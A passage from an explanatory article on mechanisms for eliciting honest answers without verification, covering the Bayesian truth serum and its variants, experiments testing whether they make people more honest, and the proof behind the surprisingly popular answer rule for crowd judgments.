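3. By Bayes' rule, dividing the first number by the second gives the factor by which learning of one more k signal would raise the colleague's probability for the true state. This step needs conditional independence.
4. The logarithm of that factor is therefore the improvement in a log-scored forecast of the state when the organiser adds the respondent's reported signal to the colleague's real one. Because the logarithmic rule is proper, the forecast has the highest expected score when the reported signal is the one she actually received.
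5. Averaging the logarithms over all colleagues gives the information score. The geometric mean is needed for this step.

The second result is that no other equilibrium gives anyone a higher expected information score than truth-telling. For example, if everyone says "yes" and predicts that everyone will, each answer scores log 1, which is zero. Prelec later stated a stronger version, that truth-telling is the only strict equilibrium apart from relabellings, such as everyone swapping "yes" and "no".

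This result compares different ways of reporting the same signals, so it does not rule out higher scores for reporting a different signal that takes less effort to observe. The scoring does help when everyone reads that signal the same way. If all the students grading an essay see that it is long and report its length, they will predict one another perfectly and score zero. A feature that most, though not all, of them read the same way can still produce higher scores than honest reporting. In the earlier product example, honest reviewers in a large group would average an information score of 0.10. They would average 0.15 if they instead reported an irrelevant feature that is equally likely to be present or absent and that each of them reads correctly 85 percent of the time.

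The third result is that the game is zero-sum when α equals 1. Cvitanić, Prelec and colleagues explain this in *Bayesian Truth Serum and Information Theory* by splitting the score into duels between pairs of respondents. In each duel, one person gives the other points equal to the logarithm of a ratio, the actual share of the other's answer divided by her own prediction for it. If the coin is fair, someone who saw heads predicted one-sixth for tails when the actual share was one-half. She therefore gives each respondent who reported tails log 3, or 1.10, divided by the size of the group. Someone who predicted the share exactly gives nothing. Every transfer goes from one respondent to another, so the scores sum to zero.

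With this weight, the scores also rank honest respondents by the probability they gave to the actual distribution of opinions. When the coin is fair, people who saw tails score 0.55 and people who saw heads score −0.55. The gap is log 3 because the first group was certain that the coin was fair, while the second gave that a probability of one in three. Other rules that induce honesty can produce the same ranking, but Cvitanic (2023) reports that the truth serum is the only one that does so under a technical condition called locality.

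A zero-sum game suits an organiser with a fixed budget, but it gives the group no collective reward for effort. Respondents average zero whether they think hard and answer honestly or all say "yes" without thinking. With α below 1, the average total score is (1 − α) times the average information score, so the honest group earns more and the organiser pays the difference.

### What the results assume

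The first assumption is that the group is large enough that no one person's answer noticeably changes the averages and the shares are close to what the true state implies. The result covers a respondent who considers lying on their own, but not respondents who agree on their answers in advance, because together they can change the averages.

The second assumption is that respondents share a prior about how opinions might be distributed. This fails if, for example, a researcher attributes her pessimism about an alignment method to her temperament and thinks most of her colleagues are naturally more hopeful. She then has no reason to treat her own opinion as evidence of theirs, or to expect them to underestimate how common her opinion is.

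The third assumption is that people share an opinion exactly when they draw the same inference from it about others. This can fail because people with the same answer may draw different inferences. Two researchers may both say that a method would fail, one because of an experiment everyone has read about and the other because of an unpublished result. They will make different predictions about the panel, even though the questionnaire treats them as the same. Baillon (2017), in *Bayesian markets to elicit private information*, gives the related case of a population with experts and non-experts. The truth serum can handle this by offering four answers (expert yes, expert no, non-expert yes and non-expert no), but respondents then have to predict the share of people who will choose each one.

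People with different answers may also draw the same inference. *Honesty via Choice-Matching* (Cvitanić, Prelec and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of gender. If everyone already knows the proportion of women in the group, a woman learns nothing new about it from her own gender. Everyone makes the same correct prediction, every answer has an information score of zero, and the payment no longer distinguishes honest answers from false ones. The paper's remedy is to ask about gender together with something less well known, such as a favourite drink, and have respondents predict how common each combination is. A panel on AI risk could have this problem if a recently published survey had shown how its members were divided.

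Prelec also assumes that respondents care only about maximising their score, which rules out conflicts of interest.

### Is this humanity's final century?

Prelec's 2004 paper applies the serum to the question of whether this is humanity's final century. No ordinary scoring rule could handle this question, because nobody who correctly said yes could collect the payment. With the truth serum, each score depends only on the replies, so the organiser can pay the experts as soon as they have all replied.

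The experts report probabilities, and each probability counts as a separate answer. Each expert also predicts how the others' probabilities will be distributed. Prelec shows that an expert who believes the probability is 90 percent maximises her expected score by reporting 90 percent, whether the experts' common prior was 50 percent or 20 percent.

A simple model of this assumes that the experts' evidence is independent given the true answer. With a prior of 50 percent, the evidence is equally likely to leave an expert at any probability p between 0 and 1. With a prior of 20 percent, low probabilities are more likely, with a density proportional to (1 − p)³. In a large panel, the expert who believes 90 percent has these expected information scores.

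| She reports | Prior of 50% | Prior of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.00 | 0.62 |
| 70% | 0.17 | 0.81 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| 99% | 0.12 | 0.77 |

Under either prior, her expected score falls if she moves her report toward the middle or claims near-certainty. When the prior is 20 percent, an opinion of 90 percent is expected to be rare, and few colleagues would predict many such reports. She therefore has no incentive to hide an alarming view just because most of the panel may not share it, which is an advantage over rewarding agreement.

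The calculation takes the expert's belief as given and finds the report with the highest expected score, so it doesn't show that 90 percent is the right probability. The scores do rank respondents, but by the probability they gave to the panel's actual distribution of opinions rather than to the correct answer. Prelec draws a conclusion about the truth only if that distribution contains enough information to establish a single correct answer, which a very large number of independent signals could provide. In note 28 of the 2004 paper, however, he concedes that assuming experts' signals are independent is unrealistic.

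Suppose fifteen of twenty experts accept the same flawed argument for a high probability, and each treats it as her own evidence. If the panel predicted that 50 percent would give this answer and 75 percent did, the answer gets an information score of 0.41. The organiser then rewards all fifteen for honest answers that rest on the same mistake.

### A serum for small panels

Twenty experts are not a large sample, and the original serum can fail badly in small groups. Witkowski and Parkes give an example with three people. Put in terms of product reviews, 70 percent of products are good, and a reviewer sees "high" with probability 0.8 if the product is good and 0.1 if it is bad. A reviewer who sees "high" puts the probability that a colleague also sees it at 0.76. If her colleagues are honest, she expects to score −0.45 for telling the truth and 0.30 for answering "low".

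This is because the organiser cannot estimate the actual share well. To score her against one colleague, he leaves out both of their reports, which leaves only one. He also adds one imaginary report for each answer, to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. Even if the remaining report is "high", he records a share of two-thirds for "high". This is below the 76 percent that the colleague predicted, so "high" looks surprisingly rare. In a very large group with the same prior, honesty would earn 0.19 and lying −0.24. How large the group has to be depends on the prior, which the organiser does not know.

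Witkowski and Parkes's robust Bayesian truth serum asks the same two questions but works for any group of at least three people. To score Alice, the organiser takes Bob's prediction of the share of "high" reports and raises it if Alice answered "high" or lowers it if she answered "low". The prediction moves by its distance from 0 or 1, whichever is nearer. The organiser then scores the adjusted prediction as a forecast of Carol's answer, using a quadratic rule related to the Brier score, and scores Alice's own prediction against Carol's answer in the same way.

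Suppose Alice saw "high" and Bob saw "low". Bob predicts 34 percent, which the organiser moves to 68 percent if Alice says "high" and to zero if she says "low". If Alice knew what Bob had seen, she would put the chance that Carol saw "high" at 66 percent, which is much closer to 68 than to zero. If Bob saw "high" too, he predicts 76 percent, which the organiser moves to 100 or 53. Alice would then put the chance at 80 percent, which is closer to 100. Under the quadratic rule, the forecast closest to a person's belief has the highest expected score, so Alice should say "high" in both cases. Her expected score for the answer is 0.79 if she is honest and 0.66 if she lies. Witkowski and Parkes do not use the logarithmic rule because it lacks this property.

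Each person's total lies between 0 and 2, so nobody can owe money. However, the method still assumes a common prior and handles only yes-or-no questions. Coordinated answers can also once again pay more than honest ones. If everyone says "high" and predicts 100 percent, each gets the maximum of 2, while an honest reviewer who saw "high" expects 1.61. Witkowski and Parkes suggest fixing the total budget, leaving out one randomly chosen person and giving her whatever the others do not earn. This requires at least four people and ensures that the truthful equilibrium pays them no less than any other.

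Radanovic and Faltings (2013), in *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Non-Binary Signals*, extend the method to questions with more than two answers. Their version also requires that people who hold an opinion expect it to be more common than people with other opinions do. This always holds with two possible signals and a common prior, but it may not with three or more signals.

### Bets in place of predictions

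Many people find it hard to predict what share of respondents will give each answer. Baillon's Bayesian market replaces the prediction with a bet. Respondents trade an asset whose final value is the share of people who answered yes.

Each person first answers yes or no. The organiser then draws a price at random between 0 and 1. Those who said yes may buy at that price, and those who said no may sell. All trades are with the organiser. The organiser sells to the yes side only if most of the no side are willing to sell, and buys from the no side only if most of the yes side are willing to buy.

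In the earlier product example, let "high" count as yes. Reviewers who saw "high" expect the asset to be worth 0.66, and those who saw "low" expect 0.41. At a price of 0.50, both sides want to trade. At 0.80 nobody wants to buy, so the organiser does not let anyone sell either. A reviewer who saw "high" but answered "low" could therefore sell only at prices between 0.41 and 0.66. She thinks the asset is worth 0.66, so she can't expect to profit by lying. If she answers honestly, her expected profit is half the square of the gap between 0.66 and 0.41, or about 0.03, which is about $3 if the asset pays up to $100.

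If everyone gives the same answer, one side of the market is empty and nobody earns anything, so people who expect this have no reason to take part. Everyone giving the opposite of their true answer is also an equilibrium, but Baillon thinks it would be hard to coordinate on. In small groups, the asset's value depends on the answers of three other participants chosen at random, so at least four people are needed, and the organiser cancels the trade if all three agree.

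Baillon also shows that the method tolerates some differences in priors, as long as each person expects those who share her answer to have beliefs closer to hers than those who do not. The method fails if some people think they are so unusual that they expect others to disagree with them. He advises against using it to ask about shameful behaviour, because people tend to underestimate how often others break social norms. He suggests it for questions that ordinary prediction markets cannot settle, such as whether climate change will be a serious problem for future generations, or whether a different decision would have turned out better.

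The basic market assumes that people already have their information. In *Peer prediction markets to elicit unverifiable information*, Baillon, Peker and van der Zee (2024) let respondents decide whether to pay for it, and find an equilibrium in which people want the information and trade according to what they learn. The basic market also leaves the organiser to combine the answers. In *Follow the money, not the majority*, Baillon, Tereick and Wang (2025) build on it to reward accuracy and aggregate information about events that will never resolve.

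### Choice matching

Choice matching, the method in *Honesty via Choice-Matching*, keeps the vote prediction but drops the search for surprisingly common answers. A respondent's payment is

λS + (1 − λ)S̄,

where S is the score for her own prediction, S̄ is the average prediction score of the other people who gave the same answer as she did, and λ is a weight between 0 and 1. If nobody else gave one of the possible answers, she receives nothing.

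A reviewer in the product example who saw "high" predicts that 66 percent of the others will answer "high". If she answers "high" too, the organiser groups her with people who made the same prediction. If she answers "low", he groups her with people who predicted 41 percent, which she thinks is too low. In a large group with logarithmic scoring, she expects S̄ to be −0.64 if she answers "high" and −0.77 if she answers "low". The peer-prediction method gives the same expected scores, but here the forecast for each answer comes from the people who gave that answer.

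The method allows any number of answers, but the group must have at least two more members than there are answers. Only some members need to make predictions, and the organiser can pay the rest based on S̄ alone. Cvitanić and colleagues assume in the basic proof that people with the same opinion make identical predictions, but they show that honesty remains an equilibrium as long as predictions are closer among people who share an opinion than between people who don't.

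The rule that every answer must appear discourages respondents from all giving the same answer, because they would then receive nothing. This could be a problem for a panel that really is unanimous. If twenty researchers all thought that a method would fail, they would earn nothing for saying so. The proof also requires each of them to believe that the other answers might appear.

Cvitanić and colleagues also describe a case where a respondent would do better to lie. If a survey asks people for their occupation and then has them predict how common each occupation is, a respondent may claim to be a labour economist, because labour economists probably make the best predictions. An expert panel could have the same problem if one side is known to have a better idea of what the whole field thinks. The organiser can avoid this by replacing the prediction with another task in which people with different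 opinions would make different choices. For a new consumer product, they suggest letting each person pick a favourite from a list of existing products. Each person then receives either their own pick or the pick of someone who gave the new product the same rating. Cvitanić and colleagues do not propose a comparable task for experts who disagree about a scientific question.

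## Experiments on whether these payments make people honest

The proofs for these methods assume that people maximise their expected payments and trust one another to answer honestly. Testing whether real people behave this way is hard, because an experimenter has to know what respondents actually think to measure their honesty. Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, avoided this problem by asking people whether they recognised things that do not exist.

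### Invented names and films

In Weaver and Prelec's first experiment, 133 people said which of 72 names and terms they recognised from fields such as history, philosophy and the life sciences. The researchers had made up 24 of the items. They told the truth-serum group that a scoring method invented by an MIT professor rewards honest answers, and that the top-scoring third would get $25 each. They asked the control group to be honest and gave $25 to a third of its members at random. Some people in each group also earned 10 cents for every item they claimed to recognise, which gave them a reason to exaggerate.

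The second experiment had 117 participants and 60 items, 20 of them invented. The reward for claiming an item rose to 25 cents, and participants saw their payment after every answer. The table gives the share of invented items that people claimed to recognise.

| Payment | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 20% | 24% |
| Paid to exaggerate | 42% | 55% |
| Truth serum | 14% | 13% |
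| Truth serum and paid to exaggerate | 14% | 16% |

When people weren't paid for exaggerating, the truth serum barely changed how many real items they claimed (57 percent against 58 in the first experiment, 54 against 58 in the second), so they weren't just saying no to everything. In another experiment, 70 people earned 15 cents for each item they claimed. The truth-serum group claimed 21 percent of the invented items, while people who had signed an oath to tell the truth claimed 52 percent. No group had neither the truth serum nor the oath, so the oath may have had some effect too.

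Even with the truth serum, many people claimed to know a few of the invented items. In the second experiment, 54 percent of the group with the truth serum alone claimed to know the grammatical term "interjunction", and 43 percent claimed to know a film called *Sister Act 3: Soul Remedy*. Weaver and Prelec think many of them confused these with real things, in which case paying for honesty would not help.

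The scores also show how much the method depends on other people being honest. In the first experiment's truth-serum group, claiming an invented item received an average information score of −0.99. When Weaver and Prelec applied the same formula to the people paid only to exaggerate, claiming an invented item scored 0.23 and denying it scored 0.08, because so many people exaggerated that false claims were more common than the group had predicted. If the formula had determined their pay, people in that group would have earned more by claiming invented items than by denying them.

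### Research psychologists on their own conduct

Prelec and two colleagues tested the truth serum in a survey of experts published in 2012. They e-mailed 5,964 academic psychologists at major American universities and asked whether they had ever engaged in each of ten questionable research practices. About 36 percent responded, and a third of those did not finish. The survey was anonymous, so the researchers could not pay people individually and promised to give money to charity instead. They told the truth-serum group that more truthful answers would mean a larger donation, and gave them a link to Prelec's 2004 paper. They told the control group only that they would make a donation. These are the admission rates for five of the ten practices.

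| Practice | Control | Truth serum |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving out some of a study's outcome measures | 63.4% | 66.5% |
| Leaving out some of a study's conditions | 27.7% | 27.4% |
| Stopping data collection early after getting the desired result | 15.6% | 22.5% |
| Claiming to have predicted an unexpected finding | 27.0% | 35.0% |
| Falsifying data | 0.6% | 1.7% |

Only the differences for stopping early and for claiming to have predicted a finding were statistically significant after correction for the ten comparisons. The truth serum tended to have more effect on practices that respondents found harder to defend, as one would expect if those are the ones people hide. But this pattern was weaker and no longer statistically significant when the analysis excluded data falsification, which very few people in either group admitted.

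More admissions probably mean more honesty here, since a psychologist has little reason to confess to something she did not do. But some of the practices are open to interpretation, and a respondent who believes an algorithm is judging her truthfulness may admit to a doubtful case.

The survey became known for its estimates of how common these practices are. Besides reporting their own conduct, respondents guessed what share of psychologists had engaged in each practice, and what share of those would admit it. To get each estimate, the organisers averaged the admission rate with two figures based on these guesses. For falsifying data, the admission rate was 1.7 percent and the estimate was 9 percent. The truth serum may encourage psychologists to report their guesses honestly, but it gives them no information about what their colleagues do in private.

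Critics also objected that the wording counted someone who had left out an outcome measure once, years ago, the same as someone who did it in every paper. In 2016, Fiedler and Schwarz asked German psychologists differently worded questions, used a different definition of prevalence, and estimated that fewer than 10 percent left out outcome measures. Agnoli and colleagues repeated the original survey in Italy in 2017 and found that 47.9 percent admitted doing so. The two surveys were also done in different countries, so wording may not explain the whole gap.

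However, Prelec and his colleagues had found a large effect of this kind themselves. They gave 133 people at a research conference a list of 25 practices. Those who could answer only yes or no admitted to 3.8 practices on average, while those who could also choose answers such as "once or twice" admitted to 6.0. In the main survey, the truth serum raised the average admission rate for practices other than data falsification from 33.0 to 36.6 percent. Changing the answer options therefore seems to have mattered more than the truth serum.

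### Trust in the assurance

The organisers had told these psychologists that honesty would be rewarded. None of them needed to understand the formula, and few could have worked out their scores. Lehmann calls this the intimidation method and compares it to an old psychology technique in which researchers connect people to a fake lie detector. He argues that most experiments on the truth serum test only this assurance. People who believed it would answer the same way even if the organiser then paid them at random.

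In Weaver and Prelec's first experiment, participants saw no scores until they had finished, so the formula can't have caused the fall in false claims from 42 to 14 percent. The assurance may have worked partly by making people more careful, since the truth-serum groups spent 7 minutes 23 seconds on the questions and the others spent 6 minutes 28 seconds. Predicting other people's answers doesn't explain the extra time, because every group did it.

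In 2017, Frank and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the assurance from the effect of the scores. Lehmann reports that they asked people to flip coins and roll dice, and paid them more for reporting heads and high numbers. The assurance made people exaggerate less, and showing them their scores after each report added little.

In their third experiment, Weaver and Prelec kept the payments but dropped the assurance. They told 27 people only that their earnings would depend on their own answers and those of earlier participants, and showed them a payment after each of the 60 items. Over the whole survey, these people claimed 19 percent of the invented items. In the second experiment, the truth-serum group had claimed 13 percent and the control group 24 percent. But the people in the third experiment made fewer false claims as they went along, and over the last 15 items they made fewer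 than either of those groups, although only the difference from the control group was statistically significant.

This is the best evidence that the payments themselves can change behaviour, but the group was small and its situation was easier than the one the theory describes. Participants did not predict one another's answers, and their payments came from fixed scores taken from the earlier truth-serum group, whose members had heard the assurance. They could also learn from their payments that claiming to know unfamiliar things lost them money, which a panel that answers a single question once cannot do.

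The assurance may also be false, because an organiser can't promise in advance that everyone else will be honest. Lehmann points to an experiment by Zhou and colleagues (2019) in which honest answers did not maximise participants' expected payments. He warns that people may stop trusting experimenters if they find this out. Experts could do so before they answer by looking up the formula.

The assurance may also work less well on some people than on others. In 2010, Barrage and Lee asked students to vote on donating money to a public good, and 40 percent were in favour when the vote was real, compared with 81 percent when it was hypothetical. The truth-serum assurance lowered the hypothetical figure to 66 percent, but it affected only women and people who were new to experiments. Lehmann suggests it may not work well on panels of mostly experienced men. Weaver and Prelec had better results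 with a vote on giving $4 to an arts agency. In their experiment, 44 percent were in favour when the vote was real, 76 percent when it was hypothetical, and 47 percent when it was hypothetical with the truth serum. They had only 114 participants across four groups, and they do not know why their results differ from Barrage and Lee's.

### Replications and an unexpected result

Two later studies set out their hypotheses and analyses before collecting data, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards. The first, Schoenegger and Verheyen's *Taking A Closer Look At The Bayesian Truth Serum* (2022), repeated an experiment in which Schoenegger had found that the truth serum changed people's answers to four out of seven questions on topics such as torture, free choice and determinism. It put the same questions to 706 people in Britain and found no statistically significant change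 on any of them, although one came very close. The study was large enough to detect an effect about as big as the original, but could have missed a smaller one.

The experiment had two more comparison groups. People in one could earn the same bonus for answers of high "quality", and people in the other predicted others' answers with no chance of a bonus. The main analysis found a few differences involving these groups, which led Schoenegger and Verheyen to suggest that making predictions may itself change people's opinions. The evidence for this is weak, since two other statistical tests found no significant differences between any of the groups.

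Even a successful replication would have shown only that people answered differently. Nobody knows what the respondents really thought about determinism, so their answers could have become less honest. Researchers often deal with this by asking about embarrassing opinions or behaviour and treating more admissions as a sign of more honesty.

Neville and Williams (2025), in *Does Truth Pay?*, took this approach. They asked 877 people how far they agreed with ten statements that the researchers considered socially undesirable, such as "Some groups of people are simply inferior to other groups." The researchers expected the two truth-serum groups to agree more than people on ordinary pay, but these groups agreed less. On a scale from 10 to 50, they averaged 23.1 and 22.9, while people on ordinary pay averaged 25.0. Paying one truth-serum group its first bonuses halfway through, to show that the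 bonuses were real, made no clear difference.

Neville and Williams offer two explanations. People who knew that an algorithm would examine their answers may have tried harder to look good, in which case the truth serum made them less honest. Or they may have thought more carefully and rejected statements they would otherwise have agreed with out of habit, such as that younger people are usually more productive, in which case the lower scores were more truthful. It isn't possible to tell from the data which explanation is right. A rise in agreement would have been just as ambiguous, although the researchers would have counted it as a success.

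Other results have been modest. Lehmann describes a 2022 survey by Baillon, Bleichrodt and Granic in which the truth serum made no difference to people's answers about their health, well-being and knowledge of languages. When the form had one answer already selected, people in the truth-serum group were slightly less likely to keep it, perhaps because they were paying more attention.

### When people can see the payments

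In *Trick or Treat* (2014), Gao, Mao and colleagues tested peer prediction without assuring players that honesty pays. They told players on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, a story about children collecting sweets at Halloween. Each player secretly received either M&M's or gummy bears from the same house, then told a clown which they had got. The chances matched the earlier product example, with gummy bears in place of "high". Players saw a table of the payments for every combination of claims and had to pass a quiz before starting. They played 20 or 30 rounds with the same partners, and could see the claims from previous rounds but not talk to one another.

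Gao and colleagues tried four payment rules, each of which made honesty an equilibrium.

| Payment rule | Pay per round if all are honest | Pay per round if all make the same claim | Games that ended with everyone making the same claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching, with more for M&M's | $0.91 | $1.50 or $1.20 | About 46% on M&M's |
| Matching, with equal pay for both | $0.98 | $1.50 | 36% on gummy bears |
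| Players gain by breaking a unanimous claim | $0.90 | $0.80 | Not an equilibrium |
| Unanimous claims pay little | $0.50 | $0.15 | Under 2% |

Under the two matching rules, at most about 5 percent of games ended with everyone honest. Under the second rule, matching reports paid the same for either kind of sweet, and players tended to settle on gummy bears because they were slightly more common. Some said afterwards that they had done this on purpose.

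The last two rules, which used four players instead of three, removed the reward for unanimity. This stopped players from all making the same claim, but they did not settle on honesty in any game. Under the third rule, more than half the players made claims that had little to do with what they had received. Theorists have worked hard to make uninformative equilibria pay badly, but here that was not enough to make people honest.

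Gao and colleagues paid another group a flat 90 cents per round. Two-thirds of this group were honest in every round, compared with about 15 to 20 percent under three of the peer-prediction rules. The payment was not the only difference, because the flat-fee players played alone and could not see anyone else's claims. But they had no reason to lie, and telling the truth was easiest. The other players had a payment table to study, and many found a way to earn more.

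Experts on a one-off panel might not do the same, because they would not see one another's reports round after round, and few would have such a simple table to work from. The risk is greater for reviewers who serve on the same committee every year. The experiment also left out effort. A player learned without effort which sweet she had received, while an expert may need a week to form an opinion. Gao and colleagues suggest that peer prediction may be better suited to cases where honest answers take much more work than strategic ones.

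### Payments for effort

Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on a task that required effort. They recruited 1,284 people online to answer ten forecasting questions and divided them into three groups. They paid one group a flat fee and another for accuracy. They told people in the third group that the way to earn the most was to predict the forecasts of a separate group of superforecasters. Both incentives produced significantly more accurate forecasts than the flat fee, and the difference between the two was not statistically significant. People in the third group spent as much time and consulted as many sources as people paid for accuracy.

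Lehmann points out that these people were predicting the forecasts of superforecasters, who were more skilled than they were, and probably assumed those forecasts would be close to the truth. If so, trying to be accurate was the obvious way to earn the money. Two groups of equally good experts would have less reason to assume this of each other, and might be better at colluding. A 2020 test by Mandal and colleagues had a similar limitation, because it compared participants with forecasters who were paid for accuracy. It found no significant differences between four versions of peer prediction, and every group did worse than random guessing.

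In 2016, Radanovic and colleagues used a related payment rule for students grading one another's work in a real class, a setting closer to peer review. Timko and colleagues used a similar rule in 2023 for online workers answering questions about themselves. According to Lehmann, the payments led to small but statistically significant improvements in both cases. The organisers had explained the rule's basic features, but it is unclear whether participants understood how it worked.

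Karger and colleagues also tried their method on a question whose answer nobody can check. They asked two teams of experienced forecasters how many COVID-19 deaths various policies would prevent, and had each team predict the other's estimates. The two teams gave fairly similar answers, but because the method rewards similar answers, this is weak evidence that they were right.

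## The surprisingly popular rule and its proof

Payments can at best give the organiser honest answers, which he still has to combine into one. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) proposed a way to do this in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, using the votes and vote predictions that the truth serum also collects. The organiser averages the predictions and picks the surprisingly popular answer, which is the one that gets a larger share of the votes than the average prediction. If 40 percent of a panel vote that an alignment method would work, and the panel predicted on average that 25 percent would vote this way, he concludes that it would work, although 60 percent of the panel disagree.

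A majority vote compares each answer's share with one half and ignores what voters expected others to say. A confidence-weighted vote gives more weight to people who are surer of their answers, but it also ignores these expectations. The truth serum compares actual votes with predicted ones to set payments. The surprisingly popular rule uses the comparison to select an answer and pays nobody, so it relies on respondents being honest already.

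### Philadelphia and Columbia

Prelec and colleagues illustrate the rule by asking whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people say yes because they know only that it is a large, historic city in the state, while those who say no probably know that the capital is Harrisburg.

In the model, everyone starts by giving yes a probability of 7/12, which represents common knowledge. If yes is right, 20 out of 21 people will vote yes, compared with two out of three if it is wrong. Respondents know these figures but not whether yes is right, and each treats her own vote as evidence.

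The probability that yes is right and a panelist votes yes is 7/12 × 20/21 = 5/9. The probability that yes is wrong and she votes yes is 5/12 × 2/3 = 5/18. The first is twice the second, so a yes voter is two-thirds sure of her answer. She predicts that 2/3 × 20/21 + 1/3 × 2/3 = 6/7 of the panel will vote yes. By the same calculation, a no voter is five-sixths sure of her answer and predicts that 5/7 will vote yes.

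When the correct answer is no, as it is here, two-thirds of a large panel vote yes. The average prediction for yes is 2/3 × 6/7 + 1/3 × 5/7, or 81 percent. Yes gets 14 points less than predicted and no gets 14 points more (33 percent instead of 19), so the rule picks no. If Philadelphia had been the capital, 95 percent would have voted yes against an average prediction of 85 percent, and the rule would have picked yes.

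Prelec and colleagues compare this with a model of another question, whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina. The correct answer is yes.

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability of yes | 7/12 | 1/3 |
| Share voting yes if yes is right | 20/21 | 2/3 |
| Share voting yes if no is right | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| Actual share voting yes | 67% | 67% |
| Yes voters' confidence in their answer | 67% | 67% |
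| No voters' confidence in their answer | 83% | 83% |
| Yes voters' prediction for yes | 86% | 50% |
| No voters' prediction for yes | 71% | 25% |
| Average prediction for yes | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

### What votes and confidences leave out

An organiser who saw only the votes and confidences could not tell these two questions apart. A majority vote gives "yes" for both, and so does a confidence-weighted vote, because two-thirds of the panel at 67 percent outweighs one-third at 83 percent. Choosing the answer with the most confident supporters gives "no" for both. Averaging everyone's probability for "yes" gives exactly 50 percent in each case. Any other formula that uses only these numbers also gives the same result for both questions, so it gets one wrong.

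Theorem 1 in the 2017 paper generalises this. The theorem assumes an infinitely large panel of perfect reasoners. For any answer that nobody on the panel has ruled out, some possible prior and set of vote shares would have produced exactly the panel's votes and beliefs with that answer being correct.

The missing information is the prior. Libgober (2021), in *Identifying Wisdom (of the Crowd)*, points out that a set of beliefs is compatible with any prior that lies between them. In both capital questions, yes voters give yes a probability of 2/3 and no voters give it 1/6, so the prior could be anywhere between 17 and 67 percent. Before consulting their own memories, respondents should have expected 83 percent of votes to be yes under the Philadelphia prior and 33 percent under the Columbia prior. The actual yes vote of 67 percent is therefore evidence against yes in the Philadelphia question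 and strong evidence for it in the Columbia question.

The organiser can recover this benchmark from the predictions without knowing the prior. In these models, the rule picks yes exactly when the share of yes votes exceeds 83 percent for Philadelphia or 33 percent for Columbia, whereas a majority vote uses a threshold of 50 percent for both.

The organiser could instead ask respondents directly what share of people would vote yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and what share would if it were not. Libgober suggests that such questions may be harder to answer than a simple prediction. In *The Wisdom of the Crowd and Higher-Order Beliefs*, Chen, Mueller-Frank and Pai (2021) cite laboratory evidence that people have trouble reasoning separately about each hypothetical case.

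### The proof for two answers

Under Theorem 2, a panel answering a question with two possible answers will on average underestimate the correct answer's share of the votes, unless everyone votes for it. Respondents may have any number of different signals. Each votes for an answer if she thinks it is probable enough, usually more likely than not, and the panel is so large that chance does not affect the shares. The proof has four steps.

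1. People who vote for an answer give it a higher probability than people who vote against it. Learning that a randomly chosen person voted for an answer should therefore make that answer seem more likely than it did at the start.
2. By Bayes' rule, a vote can be evidence for an answer only if such votes are more common when the answer is right. The correct answer therefore gets more votes in the actual world than it would in the counterfactual world where it is wrong. In the Philadelphia model, no gets 1/3 of the votes when it is right and 1/21 when it is wrong.
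3. A respondent does not know which world is the actual one. Her prediction is an average of the two vote shares, weighted by the probability she gives each world. For the correct answer, the actual share is the higher of the two, so her prediction is too low unless she is certain of the truth.
4. Nobody who voted for the wrong answer is certain of the correct one. Some predictions for the correct answer are therefore too low and none is too high, so the average is too low.

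The first three steps require a common prior, which in the third step ensures that everyone averages the same two shares. The third step also requires conditional independence, so that a respondent's evidence affects her prediction only through the probabilities she gives the two worlds. The actual votes must also be independent enough for the vote share to settle at the share expected in the actual world.

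Schoenebeck and Tao (2021), in *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting*, give a short proof for two signals that ranks the actual and predicted vote shares. For yes votes on Philadelphia, these are 67, 71, 86 and 95 percent. The lowest and highest are the actual shares in the two possible worlds, and the middle two are the two groups' predictions. Both predictions therefore fall on the same side of the actual share in either world, so in the ideal model the organiser needs only one honest prediction. Averaging many of them helps because real predictions contain errors.

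A small panel can also divide unusually by chance. If twenty people answered the Philadelphia question as the model describes, the rule would wrongly pick yes whenever at least 17 of them voted yes, which happens about 6 percent of the time. This is still a large improvement on majority voting, since a majority would vote yes about 91 percent of the time. Even when the rule succeeds, the organiser may not have learned everything the panel knew. Chen and colleagues prove that for some small groups, even asking for predictions about other people's predictions, to any fixed depth, does not reveal what the group's combined evidence implies.

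The common prior is harder to do without. Libgober shows that if people's starting probabilities can vary with the evidence they received, any pattern of predictions is possible. Suppose the Philadelphia respondents underestimate how many people have heard of the city, so that yes voters predict a 65 percent yes vote and no voters predict 55 percent. The average prediction is then 62 percent, and because 67 percent vote yes, the rule wrongly picks yes. In this model, the rule picks the right answer only if the average prediction is no more than 14 points too low.

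### When everyone votes the same way

The rule yields no information when all the members of a panel vote the same way and expect a unanimous vote. Suppose the alignment panel starts by giving a method a 10 percent chance of working. A fifth of its members then see encouraging evidence and raise their estimate to 30 percent, while the rest see discouraging evidence and lower theirs to 5 percent. All of them still think the method will probably fail, so they all vote that it will fail and predict that everyone else will too.

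Prelec and colleagues allow for this by letting the organiser move the threshold. He could ask people to vote "it would work" if they think the chance is above 10 percent. The votes would then separate the two groups, and Theorem 2 would still hold. But the threshold has to fall between the two groups' beliefs, and he may not know where that is.

Schoenebeck and Tao ask how a person's view has changed. In their example, the members of a university department read a job candidate's CV and then interview her separately. Each member then reports whether the interview made them more or less inclined to hire her, and what share of their colleagues they expect to be more inclined. A member whose inclination to hire her rose from 10 to 30 percent reports being more inclined, even if they would still vote against her.

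This works well when there is a clear point at which everyone had the same information. An alignment researcher who has followed a dispute for ten years cannot easily say which of her evidence corresponds to the CV and which to the interview.

### Three or more answers

With two answers, one can exceed its predicted share only if the other falls short, so the rule picks a single answer unless the predictions are exactly right. With three, two answers can exceed their predictions at once, and both can be wrong. Chen and colleagues construct a three-answer example where this happens. Calculating from their numbers, the correct answer gets 31 percent of the votes when the panel predicted about 33 percent, and both wrong answers get more than predicted.

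Prelec and colleagues therefore use a different formula for more than two answers. They give answer k a prediction-normalized vote of

V(k) = xₖ × Σᵢ (pₖᵢ / pᵢₖ),

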